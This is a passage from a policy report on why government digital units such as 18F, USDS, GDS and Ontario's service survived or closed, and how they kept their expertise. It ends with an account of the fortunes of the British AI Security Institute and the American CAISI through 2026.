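Nine units are far too few to estimate a hazard rate or compare explanations. The sample is also biased toward well-known units, because those are the ones researchers and journalists wrote about. A small team that a minister quietly dropped after a year would have attracted little attention. Kaufman's study had the same bias.

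The cases are not independent. The same administration closed 18F and took over USDS. Later units copied earlier ones and hired their leaders. Paul Shetler went from GDS to Australia's unit, and Hillary Hartley went from 18F to Ontario's. Seven factors could also plausibly explain a unit's survival. If each is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and nine units can cover at most nine of them.

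But a few cases can still disprove a claim that something always works or is always necessary, since one clear exception is enough.

### What protects the organisation

A statute means legislators must vote to end the agency, and it may also lead those on the relevant committees to regard the agency as partly theirs. 18F, which had no statute, fits this explanation, but GDS has lasted fifteen years without one. The statute's wording also matters, since Ontario's Act did not cover the unit itself.

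Even a statute that covers the organisation protects its existence better than its work. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that budget cuts can leave an agency unable to function in practice without formally ending it. They excluded such cases, arguing that these are rare and often come just before a formal closure. This may be true of federal agencies in general, but a count of formal endings could still overstate how much a statute protects an agency's work.

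Independent income should also help, because a new leader cannot use budget cuts to weaken a unit that does not need the leader's money. James and colleagues found that agencies less dependent on government budgets had some protection. The Canadian Digital Service roughly fits this finding. It recovered almost half its funding from departments and grew through a change of prime minister, though both prime ministers came from the same party.

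18F is a clear exception because it closed despite its fees, while USDS, which depended on the president's budget, survived. Independent income protects a unit from someone who wants to save money but can do little against someone who wants to close it. It may even make closure easier to defend if the fees look like spending on consultants.

General pressure on public finances is a poor predictor of whether an agency will be closed. In the United States, Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a large deficit, which they attribute to the short-term cost of closing them. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that higher public debt usually made closure more likely, especially under left-wing governments.

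Closeness to the head of government helps a unit while its patron is in office, but the next leader inherits the same control over it. USDS fits both this account and the reversal with age that Boin and colleagues found.

Australia's unit does not fit this pattern, because the government converted it when it should have been safest, while it was young and its patron was prime minister. Italy is a different kind of exception, because the department that succeeded its temporary team has stayed in the prime minister's office through several governments. Being close to the top seems to increase a leader's ability to help or harm a unit, and which of these the leader does depends on what they want.

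Support from more than one party removes the most obvious motive for ending a unit. ODS fits this pattern because Doug Ford's incoming government had its own reasons to keep its opponents' unit. DigitalService had an even better start because it began under a coalition of the two parties that have each supplied a chancellor since, so neither chancellor inherited a project that belonged only to a rival party.

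Bipartisan support for a unit can disappear quickly. The first Trump administration kept 18F, but the second closed it after conservative critics had begun to call it left-wing, even though its work had changed less than its reputation. Being useful to both parties therefore makes a unit safer only while neither party sees it as belonging to the other.

Cross-party support also does not protect a unit from an ordinary reorganisation. Dividing ODS among the other branches of its ministry required no political reason. Of the protections discussed so far, cross-party support probably did the most to help the digital units survive changes of government, but it did little to protect them at other times.

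### What protects the work

Power over other departments can help a unit because departments cannot ignore it and it can point to the bad spending it has stopped. GDS's spending controls gave it both advantages. But power also gives other departments a reason to want the unit weakened, and the Canadian Digital Service has outlasted ODS with less power.

A government can also keep a power but move it out of the unit. The spending controls were useful to whoever ran the centre of government, so they survived the 2021 split of GDS, but under another team.

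Greasley and Hanretty describe a similar case at the Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety in Britain and kept its name but lost some of its powers. Newspapers reported in 2010 that the new government was considering abolishing it. The agency survived, but ministers took over its responsibility for food labelling, where it had opposed the interests of food retailers. When horse meat was found in beef products a few years later, the public spending watchdog linked the scandal to these reforms.

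A unit is harder to close when other people depend on its products. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, politicians put up with more before giving up on an agency if it is harder to close. GDS is the best example, since a government would have to find someone else to run GOV.UK and One Login before closing it.

18F had handed its main products to its parent organisation before it closed. This protected the products, but it also meant that closing 18F disrupted no important services. A unit that hands over its products protects their users better but is easier to close. GDS has never had to make this choice, because no government has yet tried to separate it from GOV.UK.

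A unit can also defend itself by pointing to its widely used products. Dommett and Skelcher, who studied 12 British agencies facing reform between 2010 and 2013, argue that agencies take an active part in decisions about their reform. They identify three kinds of defence: "technical expert", "network node" and "marginal adaptor". The team behind a website that every department uses could plausibly present itself as both a technical expert and a network node. 18F's staff also had a strong technical case, but they had lost their jobs by the time they could make it publicly.

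A planned handover differs from the other explanations because it accepts that the unit will end. The aim is to move the work to a permanent home while the people who understand it are still there and the government is still willing to help. Italy fits this explanation best, though European recovery money also helped.

ODS does not fit, because the ministry Hartley had chosen for it broke it up. The Italian team's successors had their own budget or legal identity, which made them harder to absorb.

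## What kept digital expertise in government after the experts left?

A government can keep a digital unit's products and still lose the people who understand them. Many units expected to lose these people, because they hired technologists for only a few years. Digital expertise lasted best where it became an ordinary part of government, with permanent jobs and people paid to maintain what the first teams had written down. Britain has done much of this, but it struggles to fill the jobs.

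### Hiring people who will leave

American agencies normally fill jobs through open competition. In *Smarter IT Delivery Schedule A Hiring Authority* (2015), Katherine Archuleta, then head of the federal personnel office (OPM), let them hire digital staff outside the usual rules. The appointments could last up to two years and covered grades 11 to 15, the top third of the main federal pay scale, according to Federal News Network's *OPM grants all agencies excepted hiring authorities for digital services* (2015).

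18F's parent organisation later used a version with terms of one to four years, and managers did not have to post the jobs on the main federal jobs site. But according to GSA's *Hiring authorities*, these employees did not earn "competitive status". That status lets federal staff apply for many permanent jobs closed to the public, so an engineer who wanted to stay on was at a disadvantage.

USDS limited staff to four years. In 2021 it told applicants that it ran on a "tour-of-service" model and that their commitment was not binding. GovCIO Media's *USDS Developing Innovative Approach to Private-Sector Hiring* presents the limit as a deliberate break with the federal habit of keeping people for decades. According to ExecutiveGov's *Matt Cutts Named Permanent US Digital Service Director*, the White House budget office put a two-year limit on the unit's top two posts when it stopped treating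 them as political appointments. The change in status gave a new president less reason to replace the leaders, but the time limit meant they would soon have to leave anyway.

Since the units could rarely match private salaries, they appealed to public service, which still attracts people. The renamed USDS advertises a "tour of civic duty". By late December 2025, more than 25,000 people had expressed interest in the US Tech Force's 1,000 places, according to Nextgov/FCW, although expressing interest did not commit them to joining.

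Britain has similar routes into government. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten grounds for hiring without open competition, including temporary posts, secondments and highly specialist skills. But in *Revamping government reform* (2023), the Institute for Government warned that schemes bringing in digital experts for a "tour of duty" are "notorious for failing to gain traction" without close attention from ministers and senior officials.

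The bargain brings in people who would never have joined for a career, but it also guarantees that they leave. Suppose a unit has 100 staff who all stay for exactly two years, with their start dates spread evenly. Fifty leave every year, and the average person has one year's experience there. If they all stay for four years, the maximum term, the unit still has to replace 25 people every year, and the average experience is two years.

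In *Temporary and Term Employment* (2022), OPM allowed agencies to offer longer terms, of up to ten years, in certain science and technology jobs where demand for such terms was greatest. The ten-year limit appears in the current federal regulations (eCFR). With ten-year terms, the imaginary unit would lose only ten people a year, but someone who wants two years away from a technology company may not want ten.

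### What turnover costs

The Institute for Government's *Moving on* (2019) estimated that excessive turnover cost the British government up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity, or less than £200 per civil servant. The institute argued that the indirect costs were higher, because changes of leadership had helped send major projects off course and weak institutional memory had damaged policy. It did not estimate these indirect costs but gave examples, such as a Treasury welfare team that changed almost entirely in three years.

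Most of the turnover was movement inside the government. Only about 9% of staff left the civil service each year (Johnstone, 2019, *Cabinet Office and MHCLG top staff turnover league table*), but one in four left the Cabinet Office in 2017–18, the same rate as in a unit where everyone serves four years. The institute blamed an internal jobs market in which anyone could apply for any post at any time, and a pay cap that forced officials to change jobs to get a rise.

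The institute later corrected its claim that senior civil servants stay in post for less than two years on average. The data showed how long they had been in post so far, so their full stays would be longer than the claim suggested.

Turnover, including moves between departments, has since fallen from 12.7% in 2023–24 to 8.9% in 2024–25. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) warns against assuming the problem is solved, since recruitment freezes may have left people with fewer jobs to move to. Only 3.1% of civil servants resigned in 2025–26 (Markson, *Civil Service Statistics*).

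None of these figures shows what turnover does to the work. A badly run team may lose more people because it is badly run. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, found a way around this problem by studying schools in Brazil, where mayors have a lot of control over who works in them. The study worked like this:

1. It took the mayoral elections of 2008 and 2012 and compared towns where the ruling party barely lost with towns where it barely won. In such close races the result is almost a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.
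2. It measured how many headmasters and teachers each group replaced, and how pupils scored in tests a year after the election.
3. It repeated the comparison for schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control.

In municipal schools, a change of party raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 points for teachers, according to an earlier version of the study by Akhtari and colleagues (2018). Test scores fell by 0.08 standard deviations for fourth-graders and 0.05 for eighth-graders, according to the American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). A drop of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 47th percentile. That is small for one child, but it is about a third of the effect of some of the most successful education programmes, and it applied across a whole town.

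A change of party had no effect on staffing or scores in schools outside the mayor's control, which rules out a general shock to the town. Money does not explain the result either, because the share of the budget going to education rose for a while after the change. The result was the same whether the new party was on the left or the right.

The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but Akhtari and colleagues found that these differences could not explain the whole decline. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training, fewer meetings and less collaboration. Part of the damage therefore seems to have come from the loss of working relationships, which a government cannot restore just by hiring equally good replacements.

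*Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos 2023) reproduced the main results behind this finding with only minor differences. *Turnover* (Toral 2024) argues that politicians who have lost an election also reshuffle staff and disrupt services before they leave office, so newcomers do not cause all of the damage.

Brazilian primary schools are too different from software teams for the 0.08 figure to apply to digital units. The study also measures sudden, political replacement, which resembles the losses at USDS in 2025 much more than a normal year, when people finish their terms at different times and can hand over to colleagues. The most useful result for the units is probably the one for schools outside the mayor's control, which had the same change of mayor but kept their staff.

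### A profession with its own pay

The British civil service groups people with similar skills into professions that cut across departments. The digital profession already had 18,000 members when the UK government announced the creation of CDDO in January 2021, and the head of the new office also became head of the profession.

The profession's main tool is the capability framework, a published list of roles that describes each job, the skills needed at each level and the usual civil service grade. A department that loses its lead designer can therefore advertise for another without working out what a lead designer does. The list at first left out the most senior posts, but officials added them in 2024 to show specialists a path to the top, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Making leadership more visible* (2024).

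Officials have kept the framework going through the reorganisations described earlier. Government Digital and Data's *Roadmap* was current as of 2 September 2026, about a month after the profession's move to the culture department became public. The profession's leadership has been much less stable. The Institute for Government counted seven heads of GDS in ten years, and Civil Service World's account of the latest appointment shows that the profession had three heads between September 2025 and August 2026.

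The civil service's digital profession grew by 152% between 2016 and 2025, faster than any other profession. Some of this growth may come from better record-keeping, as the Institute for Government notes that departments have been encouraging staff to report their profession. In a parliamentary answer, *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray said that the digital workforce rose from 4.9% to 5.2% of the civil service in the six months to October 2025, or to 5.7% if cyber security and some other roles are included. The government wants 10% by 2030. Growing at the same pace from 5.7%, the workforce would reach 10% in late 2032.

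The profession departs furthest from ordinary civil service practice on pay. High performers can earn more each year without changing jobs, which addresses one of the causes of turnover that *Moving on* identified. At the Home Office, for example, a specialist receives an allowance on top of base pay, up to a maximum that depends on grade and the result of a skills assessment. The Home Office's *Pay Framework Allowance (PFA)* specifies that the allowance is neither pensionable nor contractual, so it is less secure than a higher salary.

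For years departments applied the pay framework unevenly, as the government admitted in a strategy quoted in Horton (2025), *Government's plans to address civil service digital skills gap welcomed*. In March 2025 the government approved an updated version for all departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI specialists*. But in 2026 Emran Mian, then the technology department's top official, told Civil Service World that pay was "a real constraint" (*'Not just a policy department'*).

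The UK government's *State of digital government review*, from January 2025, shows how large the gaps were.

| Role | Civil service pay compared with the private sector | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Business analyst | −£24,000 | −37% |
| Technical architect | −£30,000 | −36% |
| Cyber security specialist | −£23,000 | −35% |
| Product manager | −£25,000 | −35% |
| Development operations engineer | −£25,000 | −35% |
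| Test engineer | −£15,000 | −27% |
| Software developer | −£5,000 | −10% |
| Infrastructure engineer | −£5,000 | −9% |

Recruitment got harder over the same period. Departments filled about 80% of the digital jobs they advertised in 2020 and about 50% in 2024. The last good vacancy count, in the Central Digital and Data Office's *Government digital and data workforce growing at record rate* (2023), was 3,905 empty posts, or 12%, against a target of less than 10%. Civil Service World's *Uncompetitive tech salaries hindering recruitment, retention* reports that researchers at the defence think tank RUSI found one senior post had stayed empty for almost three years.

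Low pay seems to deter people from joining more than it makes them leave. The review put yearly departures among digital staff at 6% to 15%, which it described as low, and some of those who left moved to other public bodies. Its greater concern was who left, since managers rarely removed poor performers and had few ways to reward good ones. Australia has a similar pattern. The Australian Government's *APS Digital Workforce Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 71% of agencies reported critical shortages of digital skills, but only 11% of the digital staff who wanted to leave gave higher pay as the reason.

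The profession has preserved the job descriptions and a career structure, though around 45% of the review's civil service respondents still thought career paths were poorly defined. It has done less to fill the jobs. A strategy for the digital workforce up to 2030 was due in June 2026 but had not appeared by the start of July, according to *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (Trendall, 2026).

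### Renting expertise

Departments that cannot hire digital experts can usually get them through contracts instead. The UK government's review counted around 80,000 permanent digital staff and 20,000 contractors across the public sector, plus tens of thousands of people working for outside suppliers. Public bodies spent £26 billion on digital and data in 2023. Less than a fifth went on permanent staff, while more than half, £14.5 billion, went on contractors, consultants and companies that run services for the government.

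The average contractor cost £182,000 a year and the average permanent employee £61,000. Contractors may do more senior work, so the comparison probably exaggerates the waste. But a department could raise a permanent employee's pay by £30,000, the biggest gap in the table, and still spend half what it spends on the average contractor. This is why the government expects the new pay framework to pay for itself.

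Budget rules often push departments toward outside suppliers. Headcount limits stop them from hiring, and they can sometimes pay for outside help from capital budgets, which are easier to obtain than money for salaries. The review concluded that the shift to outside suppliers had also degraded institutional knowledge, but did not measure the damage. A contractor can keep a system running for years, but when the contract ends, the department loses what the contractor learned unless someone on its staff has learned it too.

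### Standards and code that others can use

Published standards can reach people who never met the team that wrote them. In a survey of 76 local authorities cited in the review, 61% said their council referred to the central government's method for developing digital services. This is a decent result, since GDS has no power over councils, but councils that refer to the method may not follow it. Police forces, which also decide for themselves whether to adopt standards, have taken up many of their own shared technology standards unevenly.

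Such documents also need maintenance, which GDS's guidance did not always get. When 18F closed, its Web Design System already had a permanent owner, but its guides depended on former staff.

Open-source code can spread beyond the department that wrote it because anyone may copy and adapt it. The Ministry of Justice built Splink, a program that works out which records in different databases refer to the same person. It can link a million records a minute, and public and private organisations around the world have adopted it. If the ministry's team broke up tomorrow, these organisations would still have the program, but they would need their own engineers to fix and change it.

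### Teams in departments

Some departments built that expertise themselves. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency began moving its technology work in-house in 2015 and set up a training centre, which now runs 15 programmes. About 13% of its digital staff, including all of its junior software engineers, are enrolled in these programmes or have graduated from them. Such a team does not need a steady supply of outsiders on short contracts, and a new Cabinet Office minister cannot shut it down by closing GDS.

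A departmental team can also continue work that the central team drops. The government's central AI team built Minute, a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings, and later ended the pilot. By then the Ministry of Justice had adapted it for probation officers, and Civil Service World reports that the time they spend on note-taking has halved.

Spreading experts across departments has drawbacks. The Institute for Government found that many departments now create their own systems and guidance, which can bring back the duplication that central units were supposed to end. Expertise is also spread unevenly. The environment department had no standing team for AI and data science when the government carried out its review, so it outsourced the development of AI tools and then struggled to put them to use.

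### People who moved on or came back

When Paul Shetler moved to Australia's unit and Hillary Hartley to Ontario's, both governments gained experienced leaders. But neither unit kept its original form, so these moves did more to spread the methods than to protect them. A leader who moves abroad also leaves behind the political allies who made the methods work at home.

Governments sometimes regain experts who have left. Joanna Davinson, CDDO's first head in 2021, returned to lead it in 2024 already knowing its work from the start, but left again after about a year. British departments can rehire former civil servants without open competition, and under a separate exception they can make some temporary staff permanent. The "returnship" scheme that GDS launched in March 2026 is instead for technical people who have been out of work for at least 18 months, whether or not they have worked for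 the government before.

People who leave a unit take its habits with them, whatever those habits are. After Elon Musk stepped back from DOGE in May 2025, many of its staff left the government, but others took jobs in the agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW. One former member now runs the National Design Studio. DOGE's approach could therefore outlast its temporary organisation, much as 18F's approach outlasted 18F.

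There seems to be no good count of former unit staff who still work in government, so it is hard to say how often any of this happens. The best-known examples are people who went on to leadership positions, and they are probably not typical.

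## What has happened to the British and American AI evaluation bodies?

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023 without passing a law. Three years later, the British institute is part of the Cabinet Office, briefs the prime minister directly and is due to receive another £120 million. The American institute has been renamed twice, has no permanent head and stopped publishing its findings in June 2026. Both still test new models, but only because developers agree to it. In September 2026, the White House asked two of those developers to withhold their new models from the British.

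### Two foundings and two changes of name, 2023 to 2025

Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). This was generous by the standards of digital units, since GDS had a budget of about £20 million in its first year. After the taskforce became an institute, leading developers began letting it test models before release.

In November 2023, the US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. According to ABC News, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines.

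The leaders who founded the two bodies soon left office. Labour defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day, but the Commerce Department kept the American institute open.

Both governments then removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. In February 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. He also gave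 CAISI a new remit to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

The American change was the bigger of the two on paper, but CAISI kept testing models. It published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. In May 2026 the government also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI already had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden years, so it now had links to five of the leading American developers.

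CAISI survived the arrival of an opposing president, as 18F and USDS had in 2017, but with very little money. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI has around $80 million. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

### How AISI hired its specialists

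AISI's larger budget was useful only if it could hire specialists quickly. To fill a very senior job without open competition, a department normally needs the Civil Service Commission's approval each time. AISI and the Commission tried out a faster method in 2024, called a class approval. It works like this:

1. The department makes a case for hiring a certain kind of specialist before it knows whom it will appoint. AISI's case was that it had an urgent goal and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government.
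2. The Commission sets conditions on the type of role and on how the department assesses candidates.
3. The department can then make several appointments within those conditions without asking again.
4. It reports each appointment to the Commission at regular intervals, and the Commission publishes the senior ones every six months.

A similar arrangement, the bulk approval, covers a group of people the department has already chosen. The Commission says both kinds of approval are rare. It first let AISI hire only a small number of people under a class approval, then raised the limit once it was satisfied with AISI's reporting. Other organisations now use class approvals too.

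The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* lists fifteen AISI appointments that the Commission recorded between April and October 2025, all temporary and all for 24 months. Pay Band 2 is normally the grade of a director, with salaries that start at about £100,000. The fifteen include several software and research engineers, because the Commission counts anyone whose salary reaches that level, whatever their grade. AISI therefore pays some of its engineers as much as civil service directors, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that they could earn more in the private sector.

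AISI probably has well over fifteen temporary specialists. The list leaves out anyone whose name is confidential and anyone in a lower-paid post, such as those covered by most of the salary range in the 2024 job advertisement.

Some of the listed jobs, including Head of Alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend) and Chief Information Security Officer, are temporary only because of how AISI filled them. A body that handles unreleased models will always need somebody in charge of security. If the fifteen started at about the time the Commission recorded their appointments, all their terms will end between roughly April and October 2027. AISI may be able to extend some terms or make some of the posts permanent, but it will have to decide what happens to several senior people at around the same time.

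### Who runs the two bodies

AISI has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Its best-known technical leader, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time work there at the end of September 2026. She had been both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she stepped back because of personal circumstances.

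Leung played a leading role in setting up AISI, so it could have lost a lot of knowledge when she left, but it kept her as vice-chair. She also advises the government's AI taskforce on security. A vice-chair can still give advice, but is unlikely to supervise daily testing. The government also has to find the prime minister a new AI adviser, who may not be as closely connected to AISI.

CAISI has had a much worse year. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director, then dropped him within days. Accounts of what happened differ:

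- ABC News reports that the administration hired Burns and then fired him.
- MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.
- According to Mitchell's sources, Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected somebody else. A Commerce official thanked him and said that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

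The accounts disagree mainly over whether Burns had started the job. Only the Washington Post gives a reason, which is plausible because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's latest model.

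If the Washington Post is right, CAISI has lost a director and will also find it harder to recruit staff. Relatively few people have worked closely with the most advanced models, and most of them learned to do it at a handful of companies. A quarrel between the government and one of those companies could disqualify everyone who used to work there.

The department's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In its April statement to Mitchell, the department did not describe the appointment as temporary. It called Fall the "next Director" and spoke of leading the world in evaluating AI models.

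Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November. Because Raman also runs the rest of NIST, CAISI has had at best a part-time head since the summer.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing

While CAISI was changing directors, the White House gave other agencies the lead on some of its work. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. Its testing scheme has four main parts:

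1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency create a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber operations.
2. These agencies work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA determines when a model has reached that threshold.
3. The developer of such a model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
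4. The director of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the list of people to consult, though the agencies in charge were outside Commerce.

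A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI could continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and the newspaper called it a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

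The administration had a security argument for the pause. Officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed public report on a model's abilities which model to use and what to try. Classifying one agency's test results would also make little sense if another agency published similar ones. The White House said only that the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

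This argument is fairly strong for detailed findings about what a new model can do in a cyberattack, but weaker for the rest of CAISI's work. The classified process measures cyber capability, while the pause applied to CAISI's model reviews in general. Its DeepSeek reports, for example, warned American businesses about security flaws in models that anyone could download. Keeping such a warning secret mostly harms the people who might use the models.

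Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, made a similar case in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical infrastructure, but wanted CAISI to work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". This would have let the White House hold back dangerous details while CAISI released the rest. The House science committee had voted the day before to advance a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI therefore had supporters in the president's party, but they could not get its reports published.

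In November, five months after the pause began, ABC News reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. By then OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, had joined the calls for the government to give CAISI more money and support.

Outsiders also know little about the new testing scheme. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for records about the scheme. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public cannot see the scheme's full rules or the recent CAISI findings that were withheld because of it.

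### The dispute over AISI's access

In September 2026 the same White House office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and Bloomberg. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day.

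By then Anthropic had withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. The company had announced that only certain American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have the model.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also said the United States should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

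The first reason makes sense for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Each additional organisation with access could leak the model, so it is reasonable to fix the most important systems first. But Britain runs much of the same software, and a delay leaves it less time to fix its own systems. AISI loses little if the developer waits for it to test the model after the American review, but it loses its chance to test in advance if the developer releases the model as soon as that review ends.

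The second reason is harder to assess. The request resembled the June order, under which the government could see a model before other trusted partners did. But that scheme was a few months old, and AISI had long been testing American models before release. If there was a policy that the United States always went first, it must either have been new or have left AISI enough time in the past.

The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic was unlikely to treat it as optional, because in June the government had temporarily banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a more capable Anthropic model. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called that episode "chaotic."

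The administration then reversed its position. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, so the reason for the change is unclear. At the time, the administration was becoming somewhat more willing to oversee developers. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

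Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption was probably longer, at least for Mythos 5.1. The reversal allows developers to share their models with AISI again but does not require them to.

The episode exposed a risk that the digital units did not face. No foreign government could take away GDS's powers, although a British minister could. AISI kept its staff, its budget and its prime minister's support throughout, yet an office in Washington could still interrupt a central part of its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should rely less on its privileged access and do more research on problems such as how to verify and trace the actions of AI agents. They also think AISI could help private British firms that test AI, but warn against spreading its technical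 staff too thinly.

### Closer to the prime minister and the president

AISI came out of the dispute with more support at home. It had already moved to the Cabinet Office in July, when Andy Burnham abolished the technology department. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. If spread over four years, that would be £30 million a year, a large increase for a body with a budget of around $80 million.

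On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the growing risks. They said AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. In one passage the directors said they were highly uncertain but believed AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

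Burnham also gave Sunak credit for founding AISI and called it "a global asset". Burnham leads the party that defeated Sunak's, and most digital units lacked this kind of cross-party support. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) then gave AISI the further tasks of publishing details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, helping companies with independent evaluations and making its expertise available to other countries.

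This attention carries some risk. GDS got into difficulty partly because it took on too much while it was popular, and AISI's new tasks will compete for the same technical staff's time. Helping companies and drafting standards could also make it awkward for AISI to criticise those companies. The October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, but it gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

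CAISI has also moved closer to its head of government, but has gained less from doing so. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. In the autumn Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI has been renamed again and is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

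Trump has created other work that CAISSI could do. In September he asked the leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and practise "tremendous self-policing". Somebody will have to check whether they keep to it, and CAISSI seems an obvious choice because it has testing agreements with five companies. But by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. When ABC News asked about CAISSI, the White House talked instead about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

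Competition from other agencies may explain part of the difference between the two countries. AISI is Britain's main source of independent knowledge about models that mostly come from abroad, so a prime minister who wants to influence AI policy has good reason to support it. In Washington, CAISI competes with the NSA and the White House's cyber office, which are much more powerful and have their own ideas about who should test models. Its small budget and lack of a permanent director must have made it harder to compete.

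### How much each body has kept

The scores below are rough judgements of how much each body has kept of what it had in its first year. A score of 3 means the body has at least as much as it did then, and 0 means it has nothing left.

| Part of durability | AISI | CAISI, now CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 3: tests new models and has new work on standards | 2: still tests models, but without informing the public |
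| Powers | 2: voluntary access, which Washington has interrupted once | 2: agreements with more companies, but other agencies lead the June scheme |
| Expertise | 3: well funded, though many senior specialists are on two-year terms | 1: staff departures, little money and no permanent head |
| Independence | 2: publishes warnings, but has not had to contradict Burnham | 1: cannot publish, and reports informally to the White House |

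The two bodies score equally on powers, although they have fared differently. Neither ever had the legal power to demand a model, so neither had much to lose. CAISI gained access to more developers under Trump, but it has less control over what happens to the results.

CAISI's score for expertise is the least certain of the eight because ABC News mentions departures without saying how many people left or what they did. Losing two policy advisers would matter much less than losing the two people who know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

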